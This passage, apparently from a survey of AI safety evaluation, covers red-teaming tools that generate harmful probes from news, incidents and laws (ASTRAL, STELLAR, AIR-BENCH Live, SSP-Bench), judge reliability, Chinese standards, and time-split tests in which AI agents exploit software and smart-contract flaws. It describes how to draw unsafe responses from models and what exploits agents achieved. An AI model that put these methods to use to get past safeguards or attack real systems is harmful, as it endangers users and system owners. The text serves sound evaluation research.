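A different judge might have rated some of them safe. The judge prompt in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) includes the user's question as well as the response, and it treats a response as safe if it only analyses the question without suggesting anything harmful. Under that rule, an essay on the case for the pardons would probably be safe and a disinformation plan would not. But the prompt also lists politically sensitive topics among its categories of unsafe content, so the judge would still have to decide whether a response on such a topic is only analysis.

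### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

A week after starting to test o3-mini, the group ran the November news set on DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) report in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* that 151 of DeepSeek-R1's 1,260 responses (12%) were confirmed unsafe, compared with 15 for o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1's responses were also more detailed and easier to classify. Financial and property crime was the worst category, and every category had at least three unsafe responses.

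The group tested a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 70 billion parameters because the full model, with 671 billion, was too large for its computers. Ugarte and colleagues later described this version as a distilled Llama 3, meaning that DeepSeek had trained Meta's older model to imitate R1's outputs. Its safety may owe as much to Llama 3 and the distillation as to R1 itself. In June 2025 the group said it was testing the full model.

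The tenfold gap is also between a model that received every probe and o3-mini, which received only 695 because a filter blocked the other 565, or 45%. Counting only the probes that reached both models would compare them more fairly. The tenfold figure is still a reasonable comparison of what a user would get from each product as tested.

These results don't show whether recent events made either model less safe. The report covers only news-based probes, so DeepSeek's 12% can't be compared with its result on older ones.

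### What the judge could miss

Ugarte and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as the judge after testing eight models on 353 safe and 353 unsafe responses that people had labelled. GPT-3.5 caught 90% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 2% of the safe ones. GPT-4 caught only 74% of the unsafe responses, and Llama Guard, which was built for this job, caught 36%.

GPT-3.5 did well on this check, but it had written all 706 responses itself, in answer to BeaverTails prompts. The check is therefore little evidence of how well it judges other models' responses, or responses about recent news.

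GPT-3.5 scored lower as a judge in an independent test. *STELLAR* (2026), which presents another tool for writing test prompts, tried several judges on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, using a judge prompt adapted from ASTRAL's. GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 0.76 and GPT-4o-mini 0.79. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Ugarte and colleagues' own counts for GPT-3.5 give an F1 of about 0.94. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because different people decided what was unsafe.

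How often the judge raised a false alarm also depended on the model under test. Across the four o3-mini sets, the judge labelled 122 responses unsafe, and the researchers agreed with 79 (65%) of those labels. For DeepSeek, they agreed with 148 out of 161 (92%). The 2024 comparison of seven models used the judge's labels without this check, so its counts of unsafe responses may be too high by amounts that differ between models. The researchers did not reread the responses labelled safe in either 2025 test, and they acknowledge that some of those may have been unsafe.

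The judge's greatest weakness on recent material is that it can't identify things it has no information about. If a model mistakes a drug with a new street name for an energy drink and recommends two cans a day, the answer looks to the judge like friendly advice about a drink, because the judge isn't given the question, has no information about the drug, and is instructed not to check facts. It would probably also pass outdated advice and false denials of real events.

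ASTRAL could reduce this problem with fairly little extra work by giving the judge the news article that the generator has already found, along with the probe. Context about what the new name means would help the judge assess whether the response was safe. The assessment would still depend on the article being accurate and useful.

### What changes along with the news

A fair test of recency would change only the date of the subject. ASTRAL's grid helps because it gives every set the same number of test prompts in each category, style and persuasion technique. But within each combination, news search also changes the topic and wording.

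Some news-based probes are barely harmful. Ugarte and colleagues print one that quotes early vote counts for Trump and Kamala Harris in heavy slang and asks how to close the gap between them. Another cites a real case of animal cruelty and asks how communities can prevent more. If probes like these are common, they would help explain why OpenAI's filter blocked fewer of the news probes, and they would make a model look safer than more harmful probes would.

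Other probes barely depend on the news. One mentions a BBC report on organised crime but no particular event, then asks a question that could have been asked ten years ago. Another cites the latest book by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who died in 2023, as the work of an expert. The reports do not give the number of news-based probes that depend on something from after the training cutoff, but the set is probably a mixture of recent and timeless questions, which would dilute any real effect of recency.

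Wording alone can greatly affect how often a model responds unsafely. In the DeepSeek test, a third of the probes used slang or dialect, but these drew only 8% of the unsafe responses, while technical language and role-play drew far more. Verb tense may also confound results. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) found that changing only the tense of a harmful request changed how often models from late 2025 refused it.

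Another difficulty is that GPT-3.5 wrote the probes, was one of the seven models under test, and judged its own responses. It wrote the probes with the help of stored prompts chosen because they had worked on GPT-3.5, which probably makes it look worse relative to the other models. Its tendencies as a judge could have the opposite effect. Since it played the same roles with and without news search, this is a bigger problem for rankings of the models than for the comparison between sets. But it also makes GPT-3.5 a less convincing counterexample to the idea that older models suffer more, because the stored prompts already targeted its weak spots and may have left less for the news to add.

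Finally, the group ran each probe once. Language models often answer the same question differently on a second try, and a second news search would have produced different probes. Ugarte and colleagues cite the cost of repeating the experiment and argue that they used enough probes. They used enough to show that Llama 2 did worse on this particular set, but only new sets, written on other days from other news, could show that it does worse on news in general.

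### Later tests and similar tools

Later researchers have reused ASTRAL but have not repeated its comparison of testing with and without news. The most direct reuse is in STELLAR, a tool built by a group at the Technical University of Munich and BMW. The tool uses evolutionary search, recombining the features of probes that drew unsafe responses to make new probes. *STELLAR* ran ASTRAL offline, without live news, to make ASTRAL's results repeatable.

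Without the news, ASTRAL's grid had little advantage. It found more unsafe responses than both random and combinatorial selection on only two of the six models. In a follow-up on newer models, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, gave each method two hours per run and averaged six runs:

| Model | ASTRAL | Random selection | STELLAR |
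|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.5 | 21.0 | 90.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.7 | 20.8 | 155.3 |
| Gemma 4 (small version) | 49.8 | 50.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 77.0 | 216.2 |

The figures are numbers of unsafe responses, not rates. A slow model gets through fewer probes in two hours, so the figures can be compared along the rows but not down the columns. Depending on the model, the evolving probes found about two to four and a half times as many unsafe responses as ASTRAL's. They did so by returning to whatever had already worked, which is good for finding failures but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would meet one.

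ASTRAL's failures were also less varied than those from random selection, despite the balanced grid. Sorokin and colleagues grouped all the failures by similarity and found that ASTRAL's covered 48% of the groups on average, against 65% for random selection. The random probes could draw on some additional features, such as typing errors and filler words.

The repeated runs also give a rough idea of how much ASTRAL's counts vary by chance, which helps in interpreting the earlier results. For the four models in the table, the standard deviation between runs was 5 to 8 unsafe responses. The difference of 5 across seven models in the 2024 totals is well within that variation. Llama 2's rise of 33 is well outside it, though live news would presumably add more variation.

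Running ASTRAL offline gave up the feature that was supposed to keep it current, and this is hard to avoid. A search run a week later returns different articles, so a tester who wants to give two models the same questions has to save them. Arrieta and colleagues did that for o3-mini and DeepSeek. Their November 2024 set was a fair test of both models because they were tested within days of each other. Two years later it is a static benchmark, and developers can train on it because the group has published it online.

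Another approach is to write probes from records of past incidents. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (2026) gave a small Mistral model the titles and descriptions of incidents involving AI and had it write five harmful requests that a teenager or student might have made in each one. This ties the probes to reported harm, and a list of incidents is easier to save and reuse than a web search. But it is slower to pick up new dangers, because someone has to be affected and the incident written up first.

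Unlike ASTRAL, the test set also includes harmless requests, but the model wrote them from a general instruction, not from specific incidents. The harmful and harmless requests therefore differ in subject as well as intent, and a system could score well by reacting to the subject alone. Harmless questions about the same incidents would be a harder test, and they would show whether a system that blocks requests about a new danger also refuses to help people trying to avoid it.

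## Safety benchmarks that are updated after release

Some benchmark makers keep a test current by rewriting its prompts or adding material from sources that change more slowly than the news, such as new laws and records of past incidents. One reason is that static benchmarks stop distinguishing between good models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on testing, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, in which the top models' scores were bunched closely together on 29. Age was only part of the problem, since this had happened to 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old but also to 42.9% of those less than two years old.

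Updating a test doesn't necessarily make its content more recent. A new law may cover a harm that people have known about for years, and a rewritten prompt may be the same request in different words. Either update can change a model's score even if the model handles recent events well.

### Updates from new laws

AIR-BENCH 2024 is a safety benchmark based on government and company policies. It sorts the risks they name into a tree with four levels, ending in 314 specific risks. Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, built a system that updates this tree and its prompts in four steps:

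1. **Find new rules.** A program searches 16 sources, including the websites of the US Congress, the EU AI Office and China's internet regulator. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, picks out relevant clauses and translates them into English.
2. **Discard the irrelevant ones.** A keyword filter keeps clauses that mention a concrete harm, such as fraud or weapons, and drops those about committees and budgets. A model checks that each remaining clause describes something testable, and a person reviews the result.
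3. **Match clauses to the tree.** A model splits each clause into separate risks and works down the tree, choosing a branch at each level. At the bottom it either picks an existing risk or proposes a new one. Another check against the full list catches duplicates, and a person reviews the matches and proposals.
4. **Write the prompts.** GPT-5.4-mini drafts eight prompts for each risk, old or new, in the voices of randomly chosen people. The larger GPT-5.4 criticises the drafts and the small model revises them. The system keeps five, adds versions that appeal to authority, and has another model translate everything into Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

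The first run covered rules from 2024 to 2026 and raised the number of risks from 314 to 335. The 21 new risks came from 31 clauses, 17 of them American and six Chinese. The rest came from Canada, the EU, the UK, the OECD and international safety commitments. Naphade counts all seven sources as jurisdictions. The new risks include cyberattacks that an AI system carries out on its own, fake media in elections, and theft of a model's weights (the numbers needed to copy it).

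This is very different from following the news. Governments can take years to write a rule, and the rule usually describes a general type of harm. A clause about fake election videos can lead to a useful prompt, but it won't mention the video that spread last week. Ten of the 31 clauses came from one document, the Generative AI Profile, which the US standards agency NIST published in July 2024, before the knowledge cutoff of several of the models tested, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. The keyword filter could also miss a new danger, because it searches for harms that already have familiar names.

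#### Whether the new risks made the test harder

Naphade tested 14 models on two prompts for each risk in each of four languages, or 2,680 prompts per model. The judge model gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer, and 0 for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because their providers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other 12 models ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test includes no harmless requests, so it doesn't measure how often those filters would block them too.

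Naphade also ran the 2024 prompts on the same models with the same judge. For English prompts only, the new set was 0.06 points harder on average, or 0.07 excluding the two models whose prompts were all blocked.

One might take this as a sign that models handle new risks badly. Naphade gives no separate scores for the new risks, but there are too few of them to explain the whole drop. The 12 models averaged about 0.67 on the old prompts. Suppose their scores on the 314 older risks had stayed the same and every model had complied fully with every prompt about the 21 new ones. If each risk counts equally, the average would have fallen to:

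0.67 × 314 / 335 = 0.63

That is a drop of 0.04, but the actual drop was 0.07, so even in this extreme case the rewritten prompts about older risks would have to account for the rest. If models scored 0.2 lower on new risks than on old ones, still a large gap, the new risks would explain only about 0.01 of the drop.

Three models account for most of the drop. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62, DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, and DeepSeek-R1 from 0.59 to 0.45. Kimi K2 had ranked second of the 12 models on the old prompts, behind Claude Haiku 4.5. It may have been trained on those prompts, which have been public since 2024, or it may just respond worse to the new wording. For several other models the difference was 0.03 or less, which could easily be chance with 670 English prompts each.

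### Updates from incident records

*SSP-Bench* generates a new set of prompts each time someone runs it. Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) used it to test 24 models on safety, privacy, factual accuracy and refusal of harmless questions. For the safety test, a model generates harmful requests based on reports from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI.

Three small models then answer the requests, and their answers guide the next round of writing. Eight rounds produced 4,656 candidate prompts. A larger panel of models answered these, and a program chose 1,768 for the final test. It gave the most weight to how well a prompt separates models, measured as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that respond safely. This value is highest when half the models respond safely and zero when all or none do. The program also favoured prompts that were difficult, varied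 and unlike those in existing tests. The final set has 830 prompts based on incidents and 938 altered versions of prompts.

Deniz and colleagues compared the results with aiXamine, a static leaderboard that they had helped build. Five well-known models scored at least 93% on the leaderboard but responded safely to fewer than 70% of the generated prompts. They are the first five in this table, which gives the percentage of safe responses:

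| Model | Static leaderboard | Generated prompts | Generated prompts, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.3 | 68.0 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 69.9 | 90.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 97.0 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8 | 51.7 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1 | 55.5 | 94.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.3 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.6 | 99.1 | 99.9 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The second judge, Meta's LlamaGuard 4, rated at least 86% of each model's responses safe. Deniz and colleagues consider it too lenient, partly because its rules have no category for some of the harms in the test, such as manipulation. They had two people check 200 of the prompts, and both agreed with the intended label on 93.5% of them. The check did not cover the models' responses.

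The published figures for the main judge also conflict. GPT-4o is at 68.0% and Gemma 3 27B at 85.5% in the main results, but they are at 42.0% and 13.5% in the comparison of the two judges. Four of the five models are in the bottom five in both sets of figures, so they probably did worse than most, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

#### Whether recency explains the gap

Deniz and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what the leaderboard measures. Its safety score averages seven tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests and two tests of whether its output contains harmful language. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The τ between the full leaderboard ranking and the generated test's ranking was −0.02. It rose to 0.67 when they used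 only the seven refusal tests from the leaderboard.

That is good evidence about rankings, although the near-zero figure depends partly on the choice of models. For ten models outside the Qwen family, the full leaderboard score had a τ of 0.47.

But the mixing of tests can't explain why the scores fell so far. GPT-4o's leaderboard score of 97.3% is 2.7 points short of perfect, or 24.3 points in total over nine tests if they count equally. Even if it lost all of those points on the seven refusal tests, it would have averaged 100 − 24.3 / 7 = 96.5% on them. The same calculation gives at least 91% for each of the other four models. So the fall from above 90% to below 70% must come from the new prompts or the way the judge scored the responses.

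Prompt selection is an obvious cause. The program looked for prompts on which models disagree, which removes the easy ones that every model refuses. The selection panel also included older relatives of some models in the final test. The earlier Llama 3 models on the panel may have put Llama 3.3 70B at a disadvantage, but the panel also included Qwen 2.5 models, and the newer Qwen models did very well.

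Most of the evidence suggests that recency did not add to the gap, although it could have, since two of the five models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, have knowledge cutoffs in 2023. Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, did just as well on the generated prompts as on the old ones, while Gemini 3 Flash, about a year newer, did far worse on the generated ones. Google released the Gemma 3 models together, so the date of their training data probably doesn't explain why their scores ranged from 93.8% for the smallest to 85.5% for the largest.

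The prompts also needn't involve anything recent. AIAAIC has been collecting incidents since 2019, so many of its reports predate the training cutoffs of current models. Deniz and colleagues print three prompts that different runs produced on the same theme, and a model could answer all of them without knowing this year's news. One asks for a comedy routine about wedding customs, another asks why a meme mocking dress codes is funny, and the third asks for a satirical headline about an invented festival.

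Researchers could test recency much better by sorting the 830 incident-based prompts by incident date and comparing each model's results on incidents from before and after its cutoff. They would need to do this before selecting prompts for difficulty, or at least select equally from both periods.

#### Harmless questions

Unlike AIR-BENCH Live, SSP-Bench also tests whether models refuse harmless questions that sound risky. Models that handled harmful prompts more safely tended to answer fewer of these harmless ones. Qwen3.5-27B responded safely to 99.1% of the harmful prompts but answered only 83.9% of the harmless ones, while Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to 55.5% and answered 100%. A benchmark that updates only its harmful prompts would make Qwen3.5-27B look much better than Gemini 3 Flash without showing that it refuses more harmless questions.

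### How often China's standards call for updates

China has the most specific published schedule for keeping safety tests current. It appears in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a document numbered TC260-003 from the country's cybersecurity standards committee. Companies that offer AI services to the public are to keep:

- a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week
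- at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, updated at least once a month
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, also updated at least once a month, and at least 500 that it should answer

The 31 risks include discrimination, privacy violations and false information, as well as political content such as harming the national image.

These intervals are recommendations. Companies must make updates "in a timely manner", but the weekly and monthly minimums are worded with "should", and TC260 specifies that failing to meet a "should" provision does not affect the overall result of an assessment.

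A national standard based on this document, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the weekly and monthly intervals but puts them in an appendix labelled "for reference". The main text mentions a continuously updated set of test questions only as an example of a measure that companies may adopt. For models that run on a user's own device, companies must update the keyword list regularly whenever the device is online, but the standard sets no interval for these updates.

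The appendix also describes how to assess a company. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from the company's own collection, and at least 90% of the responses must be free of the 31 risks. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. None of the State Administration for Market Regulation's assessment steps involves checking when the company last updated its questions.

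Even a company that follows the schedule could learn little about new dangers from this test. If it added 50 questions about new scams to 1,950 older ones, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of the new questions. A model that failed all 25 would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass comfortably. The company would have to report results on the new questions separately to notice the problem.

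The standards also don't specify where new questions should come from or how many old ones to replace, so a company could follow the news closely or just reword a few old questions. The weekly keyword list is better suited to new dangers, because someone can add a drug's new street name within days. But the list is mainly for filtering text, and adding a word doesn't show how the model itself would respond.

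Researchers have turned the official list of risks into public tests. *CHiSafetyBench* (2024) used the list to test ten Chinese models. A test based on an official list can still become outdated, since its questions date from when someone wrote them. LiveSecBench, a Chinese-language safety benchmark first released in 2025, addresses this by publishing new versions labelled by date.

### Whether scores from different dates can be compared

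The main objection to updating a benchmark is that its scores stop being comparable. Kimi K2 scored 0.81 on AIR-BENCH 2024 and 0.62 on the English part of AIR-BENCH Live. Only the test had changed, so the lower score does not mean that the model had become less safe.

One solution is to run the same models on the old and new versions, as Naphade did, and measure how much harder the new one is. But correcting every score by the average difference wouldn't work, because the difference varied too much between models. Adding the average of 0.06 to each new score would leave DeepSeek V3.2 0.14 below its old score and put Llama 3.3 70B 0.09 above its old score.

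Rankings may carry over better than scores. Deniz and colleagues generated their safety test three times, and the rankings from different runs had an average τ of about 0.93. Replacing the three small models that guide the writing with more capable ones also barely changed the ranking. But the overall method stayed the same, so these results mostly show that chance variation in the prompts has little effect on the ranking. A new method can still reorder the models. Among the 12 models whose prompts got past the filters, Kimi K2 ranked second on the old AIR-BENCH prompts and seventh on the new English ones.

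#### Keeping a fixed core

Another solution is to keep some prompts the same in every version and report scores on them separately. If a model's score on this fixed core stays the same while its score on the new prompts falls, the model probably hasn't become less safe in general. AIR-BENCH Live has no such core because Naphade rewrote all the old prompts, but testers could run the 2024 set alongside each new version for the same purpose.

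A fixed core of prompts becomes less useful over time, like any other static benchmark. Its makers can slow this by keeping the core private and replacing only a small part of it in each version, so that consecutive versions still share many prompts.

Testers also need to keep the judge the same, since switching between the two judges in *SSP-Bench* could move a model's score by dozens of points, and to know which version of a model they are testing. Companies can change a model without changing its name, so Deniz and colleagues recorded the exact identifier of each commercial model and the months in which they used it. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend repeating tests on fixed versions of models. They also cite a review of 445 papers on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a small change between versions may just be due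 to chance.

Even a good fixed core can't show whether models do worse on new dangers in particular, because newly written prompts may also be harder in other ways. Testers also need new prompts about old dangers, written at the same time and by the same method as the prompts about new ones. For example, a model might respond safely to 90% of the core, 80% of the new prompts about old dangers, and 75% of those about new dangers. The ten-point difference between the core and the new prompts about old dangers would come from how the prompts were written. Only the remaining five points could be due to the dangers being new, and only if the old and new dangers were otherwise similar.

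## Tests that compare old and new software flaws, scams and drugs

A time-split test compares a model's results on items from before and after a chosen date, usually the model's knowledge cutoff. If the model does worse on the later items and the two groups are otherwise alike, missing knowledge is the likely reason.

The groups are rarely quite alike, because later items may be harder or come from different sources. Testers can check this by running the same items on a second system whose knowledge doesn't stop at that date. The effect of the cutoff is then roughly:

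(first model's score on old items − its score on new items) − (second system's score on old items − its score on new items)

If both systems' scores drop by ten points, the new items are probably harder. If only the first system's score drops, the cutoff is a better explanation.

### Why software flaws suit this kind of test

Many software flaws have a dated record in CVE, a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number and a short description, so testers can sort them by date without working out when each became known. Testers can also check many answers by running them. For example, a repair has probably worked if the program no longer fails on the input that used to make it fail. These checks don't need a judge model, which could itself have an old training cutoff.

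New software flaws are also plentiful. *SoK*, a November 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The 16,949 records from October are all dated after the cutoff of Anthropic's current models.

The later half of a time-split test also matters most in practice. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws that reached the list within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay between record and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. So when attackers first use a flaw, it almost always postdates the training cutoff of whatever model they or the defenders have.

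The date on a record can mislead, though, because a newly reported flaw may be very old. Among flaws whose code Lbath and colleagues could date, severe ones at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. A model may well have trained on that code, but it couldn't have learned that someone had found a mistake in it.

Most of these tests measure what a model can do, not whether it refuses. The tester wants the work done, so a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero. The work is often defensive, such as repairing a flaw, and refusing it would be the wrong response. A lower score on new flaws would support the argument that a model cannot give details it never learned, but it would not measure the model's willingness to help an attacker.

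### Small tests on older models

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents, which are models that can run tools and work through many steps on their own, on 200 real flaws in open-source programs. The agent gets a description of the flaw, an error report and the program's code, and must write either an input that triggers the flaw or a repair.

To check whether models were solving these tasks or remembering published answers, the researchers tested GPT-4o, with a cutoff of September 2023, and Claude 3 Haiku, with a cutoff of August 2023. For each model, they picked 15 flaws from before its cutoff and 15 from after it. Both models were already old, which left more later flaws to choose from.

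| Task | Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger the flaw | GPT-4o | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Trigger the flaw | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Repair the flaw | GPT-4o | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Repair the flaw | Claude 3 Haiku | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

Each gap is at most one flaw, or 6.7 percentage points, and one of them favours the newer flaws. The totals are 9 of 60 before the cutoff and 8 of 60 after it. Lee and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.27).

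That is weak evidence that the cutoff makes no difference, because a test this small could miss a large effect. For GPT-4o's repairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28 points worse on the newer flaws to 41 points better. Reliably detecting a ten-point drop would take around 300 flaws in each group, more than the whole benchmark contains. Scores also vary a lot by chance between runs. When the researchers ran another model, o3-mini, five times on 80 flaws, its score had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. The test of triggering flaws could hardly have shown a drop, since the two models triggered only one of the older flaws between them.

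Lee and colleagues sorted the flaws by the date their CVE numbers were reserved, which may also have hidden part of a real gap. People sometimes reserve a number well before they publish the details, so a few of the "before" flaws may have been new to the model. In other cases a public bug report comes before the number, so the model may have read about a few of the "after" flaws.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization*, ran a time-split test on a purely defensive task: finding the code change that repaired a software flaw. Software projects often don't say which change fixed a flaw, and people who maintain related software need to find it. The researchers' program uses version numbers to narrow down the candidates, then GPT-4o-mini reads the description of the flaw and picks the most likely change. The program repeats this ten times and takes the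 most common pick.

The method found a correct change for 627 of 750 flaws (83.6%). It succeeded on 22 of the 25 flaws (88.0%) that were both disclosed and repaired after the model's October 2023 cutoff, and on 83.4% of the other 725.

This study also compares GPT-4o-mini with Tracer, an older tool that follows links on the web and doesn't use a language model. Tracer scored 64.0% on the 25 later flaws and 62.9% on the full set, so the later flaws were probably about as hard as the rest. Because there were only 25 later flaws, GPT-4o-mini's true success rate on new flaws could still be anywhere from about 70% to 96%.

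However, the task doesn't depend much on memory, because the model is given the description and the candidate changes and mostly needs to understand code. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models likewise did well once they were given the missing biology abstracts.

In a 2024 study that fits the same pattern, researchers at the University of Illinois reported that an agent built on GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of 15 publicly disclosed flaws when given the CVE description, and only 7% without it. The 87% figure is out of date because GPT-4 is several generations old. The gap between the two figures is still informative because the researchers changed the input and left the model's training unchanged.

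### What newer models can do with new flaws

The best-known time-split test on more recent models uses smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency according to fixed rules. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built the benchmark SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. They looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' latest knowledge cutoffs, which they give as June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5 and March 2025 for the other models. On those contracts, Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together developed exploits worth $4.6 million in simulation.

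CyberInsider, a news site, reports that the models succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts exploited after March 2025. That count uses one date for every model, so it may include contracts exploited before Opus 4.5's June cutoff, which is itself a little earlier than the cutoff Anthropic states. The problem may be small, since Opus 4.5 did very badly on LLMLagBench's questions about the last few months before that date. But a theft that programmers discussed in detail could leave more of a trace in the training data than an ordinary news story.

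The models succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts, so a cutoff doesn't stop them from working out an attack they haven't read about. To measure how much the cutoff reduced their success rate, one would need the same models' results on older contracts of similar difficulty. The dollar total is even less useful, because a single contract holding a lot of money can dominate the sum.

Anthropic later ran Claude Mythos Preview on an updated version of SCONE-bench, and the model outperformed every other model tested. The 2025 figures are therefore a low estimate of what the best models can now do.

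The most convincing evidence comes from flaws that nobody knew about. Such flaws count as post-cutoff for every model because there is no published answer to remember. According to Lbath and colleagues, agents had found, confirmed and repaired flaws in real software without human help by October 2025. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6%. Models that anyone can download have since found flaws too. In October 2026, 94.5% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's reports on one company's code proved true.

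The survey also describes a test designed much like a time-split test. GLM 5.3, another downloadable model, developed attacks against six releases of the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each release came out.

The argument that a model cannot give details it never learned has become weak for software, because a capable agent that can read the code can often work out the details. The argument held reasonably well for the small models in the filtering experiments, which had to answer from memory. It may still hold for weaker models, or when the code isn't available.

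Real-world attacks have not clearly sped up as a result. The delay between a CVE record and the first listed attack is about what it was in 2022. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations but can't yet tell which is right. Defenders may be keeping up with the larger number of flaws, or attackers may not be using these systems much, at least in ways the records capture.

### Refreshing a security test like a price index

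Even a good time-split test becomes outdated once newer models have trained on the "after" flaws. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites the older field of computer intrusion detection as a warning. Researchers there kept using early datasets for more than a decade, although the datasets had become obsolete within two years.

One proposal is to update security benchmarks the way statisticians update a consumer price index. To measure inflation, they track the cost of a basket of goods and change the basket as people's buying habits change. A security benchmark would likewise hold a representative set of tasks and change it as organisations update their software and new kinds of flaw appear. New tasks could come from CVE records or from competitions that run a new round every few months.

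Abdelnabi and colleagues also discuss testing agents on live systems, but this is risky and makes results hard to repeat. As a compromise, they suggest combining a stable set of tasks, for comparisons over time, with a live set drawn from recent flaws. The stable set serves the same purpose as the fixed core of prompts in a safety benchmark.

*SEC-bench* shows roughly what refreshing the basket would involve. Agents did most of the work of rebuilding each flaw in a test environment, at an average cost of $0.87 per flaw, and two experienced engineers then inspected every flaw by hand. At that price, testers shouldn't need to rely on groups as small as 15 for long.

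A representative sample is harder to get. Lee and colleagues started with 38,201 records and ended with 200 flaws, because they needed programs in C or C++, a usable bug report, and a flaw that a standard checking tool could detect and the agents could reproduce. Two projects, a multimedia toolkit and an image editor, supplied 74 of the 200. The test isn't a good measure of software security in general, because more than a third of its flaws come from two projects and it leaves out most websites and phone apps.

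Sorting flaws by date controls for what a model learned in training, but an agent that can search the web may still find the published repair. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend recording what an agent reads and does during the test, so that testers can tell whether it solved the problem or looked up the answer.

### Spotting new scams

The two studies here are about detecting scams, which is different from refusing to write them. A detector decides whether to raise a warning about a message or web page that somebody else made. In a refusal test, the user asks the model to make the scam. A model could recognise a fake text about an unpaid parking fee and still write a nearly identical one for a user who claims to run a car park.

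#### A detector tested on later campaigns

King, Ozen and colleagues (2025), in *PP3D*, built a browser extension that looks for pages designed to push people into doing something unsafe, such as calling a fake support line or downloading fake software. The extension uses a small purpose-built model of about 30 megabytes, rather than a chatbot, to examine a screenshot of the page and the text in it.

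The researchers trained the model on thousands of scam pages and about 100,000 harmless ones. Several months later, they collected 137 screenshots from ten scam campaigns they hadn't seen before. The model detected all but three of them (97.8%) at a setting where it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pages. It had detected more than 99% of the scam pages collected at the same time as the training data.

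King and colleagues also tested the model on campaigns that were unfamiliar but not more recent. They took ten campaigns from the original collection, left each one out of training in turn, and tested the model on the missing one. It detected 99.3% of those pages. At that rate it would miss about one page in 137, so the passage of several months may account for two extra misses in the later set. The difference could also be chance, especially since pages from the same campaign look alike and the later set has only ten campaigns.

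The result is encouraging for this type of scam, which keeps reusing the same visual tricks. The researchers warn that the model may fail on pages that look very different from those in its training data, and two of the later pages it missed had unusual designs. The 1% false alarm rate is also less certain than the detection rate. All 500 harmless pages came from the original collection, so the test didn't measure how often the model would flag legitimate sites with new designs.

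#### General-purpose models

Chatbots and similar models did much worse in a July 2026 study. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, had nine models label 2,742 messages and screenshots as scam, clean or uncertain. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with ten worked examples in its prompt, got the best micro-F1 score, about 0.65. In a test like this, micro-F1 is the share of correct labels.

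A score of 65% is better than it sounds, because the "uncertain" label covers messages that even the expert annotators couldn't settle. The best model without worked examples, which the study calls ChatGPT 4o1, correctly labelled 92% of the scams, 58% of the clean messages and 23% of the uncertain ones. It would usually warn a person who asked about a real scam, but it would also warn many people who asked about a genuine message.

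Some small models took this to an extreme. With the simplest prompt, Llama 3 8B labelled nearly every message a scam, so it caught 98.5% of the scams but recognised only 1.9% of the clean messages. Such a model would score very well on a test that contained only new scams.

Topcuoglu and colleagues also tested how well the results carried over to unfamiliar material. They trained BERT, a much older and smaller language model, on some of their messages. It scored 0.59 on other messages from the same collection, but only 0.39 on 59,991 samples from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, scored 0.61 and 0.60 respectively.

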